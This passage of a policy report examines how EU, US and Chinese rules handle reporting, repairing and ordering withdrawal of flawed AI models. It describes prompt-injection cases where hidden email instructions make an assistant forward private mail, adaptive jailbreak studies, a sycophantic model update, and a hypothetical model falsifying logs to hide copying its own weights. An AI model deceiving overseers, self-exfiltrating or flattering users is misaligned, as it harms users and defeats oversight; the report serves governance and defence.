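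These audits mainly check whether the company follows its procedures. An auditor could find that a developer had run every test it promised, even if the model was still easy to jailbreak. The audit's formal scope also excludes the section of the Illinois law on incident reports, but the auditor could still notice an unreported incident, because the developer's framework must explain how it identifies and responds to incidents.

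### Other ways for a state to learn of a flaw

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Normally every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. A serious flaw could appear in any of these documents, but a summary may not contain enough detail for an official to recognise it.

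None of the three laws directly requires a developer to repair a flaw, but a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. For example, a developer that promises in its framework to suspend a model if the model's safeguards against biological weapons fail must do so. It can avoid this obligation by promising less, although it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

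The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If California's Attorney General agreed, the state could seek a penalty under this rule without showing that the models had harmed anyone.

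Employees may report dangers that their employer doesn't have to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but nobody has to have been hurt. An engineer who found that a model's safeguards against helping with nerve agents had stopped working could therefore tell the state even if the company had no duty to. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

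### Federal rules

US federal law imposes no general duty on companies to disclose dangerous behaviour they find while testing their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that several older laws can still apply once the behaviour has consequences.

Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A break-in through the company's own AI agent could qualify. An unexploited vulnerability normally wouldn't, because no incident has occurred. The rule protects investors rather than users, so a leak that was disastrous for one medical practice might be immaterial to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

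All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. These laws could apply if the doctors' assistant sent patients' letters to a stranger, but not if a tester used invented patients to show that this could happen.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertised its model as safe from prompt injection while hiding evidence that it wasn't might be breaking the law. This gives companies a reason not to lie about flaws, but they can often stay within the law by saying nothing about them.

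Some members of Congress want earlier reports. A bill pending in September 2026, according to Merken and Scarcella, would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would instead give AI companies a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps against harm and let the Secretary of Commerce ask for evidence that they had done so. By contrast, the flaw-reporting programme in H.R. 9333, the House bill described earlier, would be voluntary.

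President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a central clearinghouse where information about vulnerabilities can be exchanged. The clearinghouse could help warn several companies about a flaw they share. More than three months later, however, Merken and Scarcella found that no system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour they discovered.

The administration has also relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures could help companies find flaws, but neither deadline concerns reporting flaws to the government.

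Some developers had already made narrower promises. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had committed to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. California could penalize a company for breaking such a promise if the company includes it in its framework under SB 53.

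### China's two-day rule

China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have applied since September 2021. A provider that discovers or learns of a vulnerability in its hardware or software must immediately check it and assess the danger. Within two days, it must report the vulnerability to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report must include the product's name and version and the vulnerability's technical characteristics, likely harm and scope. The provider must report even if it has no evidence of an attack and no patch yet.

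The provider must also arrange a repair. If the vulnerability is in a component from another company, the provider must notify that company immediately. If downstream users have to update their software or take other precautions, the provider must tell them and offer support. American state laws and the AI Act impose no equivalent general duty to report flaws along the supply chain.

The Provisions were written for network products, so it is unclear how far they cover a model's behaviour. If a stranger's email can make an app forward private letters, the app has a vulnerability in the ordinary security sense, even if the flaw is partly in the model. A wrong paracetamol dose in a model's answer probably isn't a vulnerability. Jailbreaks are as hard to classify here as under the Cyber Resilience Act, because counting every one as a vulnerability could flood the ministry with reports.

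Article 14 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI separately covers bad outputs. It requires providers to remove unlawful content promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. The rule is unusually direct because a bad output can trigger both a report and a change to the model, even if no one has been injured.

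However, the measures concern *unlawful* content, which in China includes political material such as calls to overturn the socialist system. The same procedure can therefore require a provider to correct a model that helps criminals or one that criticises the government. The measures might not cover a dangerous medical answer unless it broke another rule. The Future of Life Institute observes that they aren't directly tied to catastrophic or frontier safety events.

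China's AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee first published in 2024, covers a broader range of flaws. It treats poor explainability, bias, weak robustness, unreliable outputs and susceptibility to adversarial attacks as risks inherent in models and algorithms, so a flaw doesn't have to involve an attacker. It also warns that security flaws in a foundation model can pass to the models that other companies build on it. The committee recommends tracking AI vulnerabilities and defects and sharing information about them, but the framework doesn't set a deadline like the one in the two-day rule.

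### Should the state hear first?

The stated purpose of China's vulnerability rules is to prevent security risks by regulating how people discover, report, repair and publish vulnerabilities. Officials who hear about a vulnerability within two days can warn operators of hospitals and power grids before criminals find it, and can check that the supplier is working on a repair. American legislators give a similar reason for incident reports. California's legislature found that timely reporting helps the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, although three of the four kinds of incident covered by its law count only if someone has been harmed.

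The main criticism is that a government may use the vulnerabilities itself. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how the ministry shares reports with other Chinese bodies, some of which have ties to the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Government hackers would benefit from learning about a vulnerability before it is patched. The sharing arrangements don't prove that hackers used any particular report, but they give a foreign company good reason to worry about submitting one. The concern also applies to the United States, where agencies keep some vulnerabilities secret for intelligence work.

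AI flaws could make this problem worse, because jailbreaks are harder to repair than software bugs and often work on competitors' models. A detailed report about one Chinese model could show its readers how to attack several American ones. If the United States adopted such a rule, a report about an American model could likewise show its readers how to attack Chinese ones.

China's rules also bar people from giving unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai who found a vulnerability in an American company's AI app could report it to that company, but probably not to CERT/CC, the American coordination centre. The restriction makes it harder to warn all the developers whose products share the flaw.

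Companies can also face pressure to report more than the rules require. In late 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported the Log4Shell vulnerability to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software. The ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the vulnerability to the ministry as well. The two-day duty applies to a product's provider, and Alibaba didn't provide the affected software.

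China is right to require reports without waiting for an injury, which would waste useful warning time. But the ministry could get most of the benefit of early warning even if reports left out the method of attack until a repair was ready.

### One unexploited flaw under each set of rules

Suppose the company that trained the model behind the doctors' assistant also sells an email app. In its tests, the company finds that hidden instructions in an email can make the app forward private emails. Nobody has exploited this flaw. The company is publicly traded and has more than $500 million in revenue, and its model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It sells the app in Europe, the United States and China.

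The table shows what it would have to do, with the New York and Illinois laws treated as if they were already in force.

| Rules | Report the flaw now? | What would require a report | When and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | No | A serious incident | Without undue delay, to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | Reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it | Within 24 hours, to a national security team and ENISA |
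| California SB 53 | No | A critical safety incident | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No | A critical safety incident | Within 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | A critical safety incident | Within 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| US securities rules | No | A material cybersecurity incident | Within four business days of deciding it is material, to investors |
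| US state data-breach laws | No | A breach that exposes protected personal data | Varies by state; to the people affected and sometimes regulators |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Probably yes | Discovery of the vulnerability | Within two days, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | No | Discovery of unlawful content | Authorities must be told, with no fixed number of hours in Article 14 |

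The company could therefore have to send China's government a technical description of the flaw without having to report anything to EU or California authorities. If the Chinese version of the app used a different model without the flaw, the company might not have to report to anyone.

The answers would be different if the company's model had falsified its logs during ordinary internal work to hide an attempt to copy its own weights, and the episode had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company would have to report this in all three American states even if it stopped the attempt in time. The AI Act wouldn't require a report, because none of the harms it lists had occurred, and China's vulnerability rules might not apply to a model the company had never put into a product.

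## Repairing a model and testing the repair

A provider can usually do something about a flaw within hours, but the fastest repairs don't change the model's weights. The faulty tendency remains and can cause harm again once somebody finds a way round the repair. Changing the weights takes days to months and may only hide the behaviour. Providers therefore often begin with a quick measure and add slower ones later.

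### Changing the instructions

The fastest repair is to rewrite the instructions that come before every conversation. The firm behind the doctors' assistant could add a sentence telling it to ignore commands in incoming mail. Writing the sentence takes minutes, and the firm can add it for every customer the same day.

The model still tends to follow such commands, and the new sentence is only more text competing with the email. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested two defences of this kind. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both.

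Narrow instructions barely reduce what a model can do. But if the firm responded to one wrong dose by forbidding the assistant to mention medicines, the assistant could no longer remind patients to collect their prescriptions.

### Adding or retuning a safety classifier

A provider can use a safety classifier to block the requests or answers that cause the problem. Its staff write rules for what to block, prepare examples that should and should not be blocked, train the classifier on them and test it on new examples.

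Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a repair that took several weeks. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost every question about biology and passed it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills. Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier passed about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

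A provider that wants to block something new has to do much the same work that Anthropic did to correct excessive caution. Like Anthropic, it can release a crude, broad filter sooner and refine it later, if it is willing to frustrate users in the meantime. Fable 5 still passes on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admits that professional biologists can't yet use it for their research.

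Wrongly blocked requests are hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

A classifier also leaves the model's abilities intact, so anyone who gets past it can use all of them.

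### Limiting access and tools

The firm could also take away the assistant's ability to send email, or require a person to approve each message. It can do either in an afternoon, and neither repair depends on how the model responds to an attack. If the assistant can't send anything out, a stranger's email can't make it forward letters.

Finding every route by which data can leave is difficult. In the Copilot leak, confidential data left through the web address of an image, which few people would have thought of as a way to send messages. The repair also adds work, since a practice that bought an assistant to answer routine mail now has to read every reply before it is sent.

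Providers can limit who has access instead of what the model can do. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic has a programme that gives verified life science professionals looser biology safeguards. Such programmes hinder legitimate users less than uniform safeguards do, but companies need time to check applicants, and an attacker may steal or borrow an approved account.

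### Returning to an earlier version

If an update caused the flaw, the provider can restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. No attacker was involved, but OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could endanger people's mental health.

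OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Staff changed its instructions late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

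OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' reaction. That reaction was poor evidence, because people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI later promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement.

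Rolling back an update also removes its improvements, which in this case were meant to include newer data and better use of memory. Any flaws in the old version return, including jailbreaks that the update had blocked. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the restored version may have had the same flaw in a milder form.

### Training the model further

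In further training, the provider collects requests that the model handles badly and trains it to give better answers. A small training run may take only hours or days, but the provider then has to check that the training hasn't made something else worse. The GPT-4o update was itself a round of further training.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra didn't refuse the remaining 8.5 per cent, though other safeguards might have stopped some of these requests. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training techniques, but Astra is a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the same training would have improved GPT-5.6 Sol.

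Further training usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The model learns to refuse a request that it could still answer, and it may answer if asked in a different way. The main drawback is that the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble the training examples.

### Removing what the model has learned

A provider may want to remove the knowledge itself, such as a private person's telephone number, from the model. Researchers call this unlearning. The provider trains the model until it performs on the chosen subject as if the material had never been in its training data.

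A neural network doesn't store a piece of knowledge in one place that someone can erase, so the training may only block the usual ways of reaching it. Nasr and colleagues include unlearning among the areas where researchers have regularly broken published defences, citing six studies from 2024. If the model doesn't give the telephone number when asked, that is therefore weak evidence that the number is gone.

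A better test is to retrain a copy of the model on half of the facts that the provider tried to remove and see whether it then produces the other half. If it does, and those facts can't be inferred from the first half, they were still in the weights. This test matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. Removing a model's knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus may make it less helpful to someone developing a vaccine, since the two tasks share many steps.

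### Retraining and withdrawal

The most thorough repair is to remove the harmful material from the training data and train a new model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones. But its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is unclear how precise or effective the technique can be in practice.

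Training a large model from scratch takes weeks or months, and the new model will have flaws of its own. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, a provider that deliberately makes a major change to a model may also have to complete a full risk assessment before releasing it. A new filter is less likely to trigger this requirement, so the Code probably delays repairs to the model itself more than repairs such as filters. This seems justified, since a retrained model can behave differently in ways nobody intended.

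A provider can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but withdrawing an open-weight model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Withdrawal is a last resort because all users lose access to the model, including firms that have built products on it. If a model's systemic risks aren't acceptable, the Code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary.

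### How well published defences last

Researchers often test a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks. The defence can do well because its designers knew what was on the list, or because the attacks were written for other models. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences.

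Researchers tested 12 defences with three kinds of automated attack and a public competition with more than 500 participants. For most of the defences, more than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks succeeded, and none proved robust. The competitors found 265 successful attacks on the defence that marks trusted text and 178 on the one that repeats the user's request. Three of the defences relied on training models on known attacks, in the hope that the models would learn to resist new ones.

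These results give reason to doubt that a single published technique can repair a model. They don't show how hard the defences were to break, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the model. The researchers also tested each defence separately, so a company that combines several may do better, especially if it also watches for repeated attempts and closes the accounts behind them.

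### What government institutes have found

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to break a company's safeguards, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. By its December 2025 report, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but some had become much harder to find. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to get answers to forbidden biological questions from one model, but more than seven hours and a new technique for another model released six months later.

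This is about a 40-fold improvement, and UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But the comparison covers only two models in one of the best-defended subjects. Other subjects were often much easier to attack, even in the same model. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). According to UK AISI, the strength of safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

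Government testers have also helped to repair specific flaws. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The repair may have been fast because the attack combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with weaknesses in the AI, and fixing one of the software vulnerabilities can be enough to stop such an attack without changing the model.

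Purely linguistic attacks are harder to eliminate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. Penligent, a security company, reports that UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. AISI developed some of them within hours, but it had extensive inside knowledge of the system that ordinary attackers wouldn't have.

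Later that month, a different test of the same model gave a much more reassuring result. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on each of four models to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI automatically combined known attack techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts. Grok 4.5 failed in every subject for $58, and in cybersecurity alone for $24. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

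The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort and doesn't learn from failures, while UK AISI's experts adapted their attacks and had more access. FAR.AI warns that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". A regulator who saw only one of the results might conclude that OpenAI had solved the problem (from FAR.AI's) or that its safeguards were worthless (from UK AISI's).

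OpenAI's routine is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, reduce its effect and test again. For Astra, it also describes regression testing, which reruns old attacks to check that later changes haven't made them work again. This is worth doing, but it only shows that the old attacks still fail. Since May 2025, UK AISI has also tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to a particular launch, so its testers can look for new attacks after a repair.

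### What a test can prove

The doctors' assistant dropped the word "not" from 12 of 400 test summaries. Suppose the provider retrains the model and the firm finds only four mistakes in another 400. The error rate seems to have fallen by two-thirds, but even if the repair had done nothing, chance would split the 16 mistakes between the two batches at least this favourably about 4 per cent of the time. If the firm found no mistakes in the second batch, it could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 0.75 per cent, or three summaries in 400.

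By the same arithmetic, a tester needs 299 independent attempts without a successful bypass to rule out a bypass rate of 1 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence.

A low rate of successful attacks gives limited protection against people who keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The table shows this probability for other filters and numbers of attempts.

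| Share of attempts stopped | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a filter fails a tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get past it. That may be enough if the provider notices repeated attempts and closes the account, but it's much less useful if the attacker can automate the attempts and spread them over hundreds of accounts.

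These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Attackers who learn from their failures break this assumption. Suppose an attacker's first attempts each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If the attacker learns nothing, 300 attempts give a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt doubles after every 50 failures, they give a 96 per cent chance. A tester who sent 300 prompts from a fixed list would have measured only the risk from an attacker who does not learn.

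Two very different filters can also have the same average, such as stopping 99 per cent of attempts. One might let each prompt through 1 per cent of the time. Another might always stop 99 prompts out of 100 and always let the last one through. Anyone who discovers that prompt can use it every time and share it. Testers should therefore report which prompts succeeded and how often, as well as the overall rate. Repeating one prompt 299 times shows only how the system handles that prompt.

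Adding a second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same examples, 1 per cent still get through.

A sound test of a repair would use new attacks as well as the original one, and would let skilled testers adapt to the repaired system. It would also check whether the repair has made the model worse at handling harmless requests. It would test the model without its filters, because they could be hiding a flaw that is still there. The Code already requires signatories to give some independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one that has already been assessed. The Code mentions large samples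 and repeated runs as ways to show that a test is sound, but sets no minimum for either.

### "Appropriate", "state of the art" and residual risk

No test can prove that a flaw is gone, so providers couldn't obey a law that required such proof. The AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to control the risks they can't eliminate. The residual risk (what remains after these measures) must be acceptable.

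The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A common approach in safety engineering is to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If the doctors' assistant were high-risk, dropping "not" from 3 per cent of summaries would clearly fail this test, because the firm could reduce the risk at almost no cost by displaying the original letter beside each summary. If the error occurred once in 100,000 letters and only months of retraining could reduce it, the firm would have a much better argument that the remaining risk was acceptable.

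For the largest general-purpose models, the European Commission defines the standard more fully in the Code. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available. "State of the art" goes further and means the forefront of research and technology. Signatories acknowledge that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, so a provider can't always justify a weak repair by showing that its competitors do no better.

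The rules for high-risk systems refer to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. A company could reasonably read this as what most experts already accept, a lower standard than the forefront of research. Either standard will rise over time. The Code also requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against jailbreaks and against attempts to remove them by retraining. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, it would be hard to argue that testing this robustness against a fixed list of old attacks is enough.

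FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards is more concrete. It lists attacks that a model should withstand. Other developers already defend against all of them in products on the market, so a provider that didn't meet the standard couldn't easily say that a repair was technically impossible. Because FAR.AI wrote the standard, a regulator should check it before relying on it. But the approach fits one of the original purposes of Article 15. In the impact assessment quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission wanted "substandard operators" to improve their procedures.

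### When an incident is "resolved"

Under the Code, a serious incident is resolved when the provider has "adopted corrective measures" to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The provider doesn't have to eliminate the flaw, which is sensible because incidents involving jailbreaks might otherwise stay open indefinitely.

However, the definition doesn't include testing whether the measures work. A provider could add a filter, declare the incident resolved and stop sending the AI Office regular updates. Other parts of the Code require providers to keep assessing their safeguards, so the AI Office could still object if the filter failed a month later.

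A provider could also delay the final report, which includes the root-cause analysis, by leaving the incident unresolved. The AI Office could discourage both tactics by asking each time what the provider changed, who tested the change, how many attempts the testers made, whether they adapted their attacks, and how many harmless requests the system now blocks. The Office would learn much more from the answers than from a statement that the incident is resolved.

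### A duty of result or a duty of effort

A duty of result would require a provider to achieve an outcome, such as ensuring that its model never helps anyone make a nerve agent. A duty of effort would require the provider to take appropriate steps, even if they sometimes failed.

A duty of result spares regulators from having to judge the provider's methods. The provider knows its model best and can decide how to spend its money. Someone harmed by the model also has little reason to care how hard the provider tried. But UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so their providers would probably have broken a strict duty from the day of release. Providers might respond by blocking whole subjects, as Anthropic did with biology, or by avoiding tests that could reveal a breach.

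A duty of effort fits UK AISI's finding that safeguards depend mostly on how much work companies put into them. But effort is easier to document than to judge. A company can hold meetings, write reports and run thousands of prompts from an old list without making its model much safer. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed their designers' own tests.

A measured standard would avoid some of these problems. For example, a regulator could require that independent experts, given a fixed budget and 40 hours, find no universal jailbreak for biological weapons. This is a duty of result, but one that a company can meet. Companies would try to prepare for the test, so the testers would need to keep some attacks secret, as FAR.AI does, and change them regularly. The 40-hour limit would also be somewhat arbitrary, and the regulator would have to raise it as attackers got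 better tools.

A strict duty of result still makes sense where ordinary software controls the outcome. The doctors' firm can guarantee that no email leaves without approval, even though it can't guarantee that the model will ignore a stranger's instructions. If a practice's letters go out because the firm skipped the approval step, the firm shouldn't be able to argue in its defence that language models are hard to repair.

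### How quickly a provider should repair a flaw

Fixed deadlines are easy to enforce and prevent companies from stalling, but they work best when a repair already exists. In 2021, for example, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix listed software vulnerabilities by set dates, normally within two weeks for recent ones. In most cases, the agencies only had to install patches that suppliers had already written.

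No single deadline suits every repair to a model. OpenAI fixed the agent vulnerabilities in one business day and restored the old GPT-4o in about 24 hours, while Anthropic took several weeks to retune one classifier. A 30-day limit would be too long for the first two repairs and impossible to meet if a company had to retrain a large model. A very short limit would encourage companies to install broad filters that block many harmless requests, because those are the quickest to build.

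A risk-based deadline would give companies less time to fix more dangerous flaws. It would also give them another reason to rate their own flaws as less dangerous, because the rating would determine how quickly they had to spend money on repairs.

The Code doesn't set a deadline for repairs, but it indirectly puts some pressure on signatories to make them. Independent evaluators who get access from a signatory must follow its disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings. The signatory therefore usually has about six weeks before the public may hear of the flaw. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk, and this exception could cover many of the worst jailbreaks. The limit also doesn't apply to flaws that other people report.

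Separate deadlines for containing a flaw and for repairing it would work better. The law could give providers a few days either to contain a serious flaw (by limiting a tool, restoring an old version or restricting access) or to explain why they can't. The deadline for the lasting repair could then depend on the remaining risk. In the case of the missing "not", the firm could show doctors the original letters within a day. The provider could take several months to retrain the model, as long as it gave the firm a date for the repair and the firm kept showing the letters until a new test found an acceptable error rate.

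## When a government orders a model restricted, repaired or withdrawn

A provider usually decides when to suspend a model and when a repair is good enough. In 2026, governments began making some of these decisions. In June, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline a day after Amazon warned officials about a jailbreak. On 2 August, the European Commission gained powers over general-purpose models, up to withdrawal and fines, though it has so far used only the mildest of them.

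### The Commission's powers, from alert to fine

The Commission exercises these powers through the European AI Office. The table lists them roughly in order of severity, with the AI Act's condition for each.

| Step | Condition | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alert (Article 90) | The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | None yet |
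| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to check compliance | It must answer accurately by a set date |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert | It must give access to the model, which can include source code |
| Demand for mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level | It must reduce the risk |
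| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | It must limit or end the model's availability |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules or defied one of the steps above | It pays up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can skip some steps. It can request information without an alert, for example, but it needs an evaluation before it can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk.

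The official text in the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and EU representatives, but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk and serious incidents. If a provider neglected its incident reports, the Commission could therefore fine it but might struggle to use Article 93 to order better reporting. The power to withdraw a model has no condition of its own beyond "necessary and appropriate", so read alone, it would allow the Commission to withdraw a model that nobody had evaluated. But EU law requires such measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence.

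Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The paper gives a maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3 per cent maximum for these. A provider could therefore be fined as much for a misleading answer to a questionnaire as for a breach of its safety duties.

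Providers have several protections. The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" before it evaluates a model or demands measures. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation.

Providers also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). Under that article, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can see the case file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings, under rules summarised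 in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The provider can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

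Most of these companies weren't yet in informal contact with the AI Office, so the requests were partly a way to start a conversation. The Commission soon took a harder tone. On 11 September, after news of further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

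In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed the requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had received about their escaped agents. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was also asking about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 6 December, it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, so the first investigation may turn into a dispute over jurisdiction.

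Four months is a reasonable time to spend on questions if nothing is urgent, but it is little evidence of whether the AI Office could handle an emergency. The Office's safety team has fewer than 40 people, and Christoph cites a recommendation to expand its staff for supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The Office can also call on the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says they had recently held their first meeting in August.

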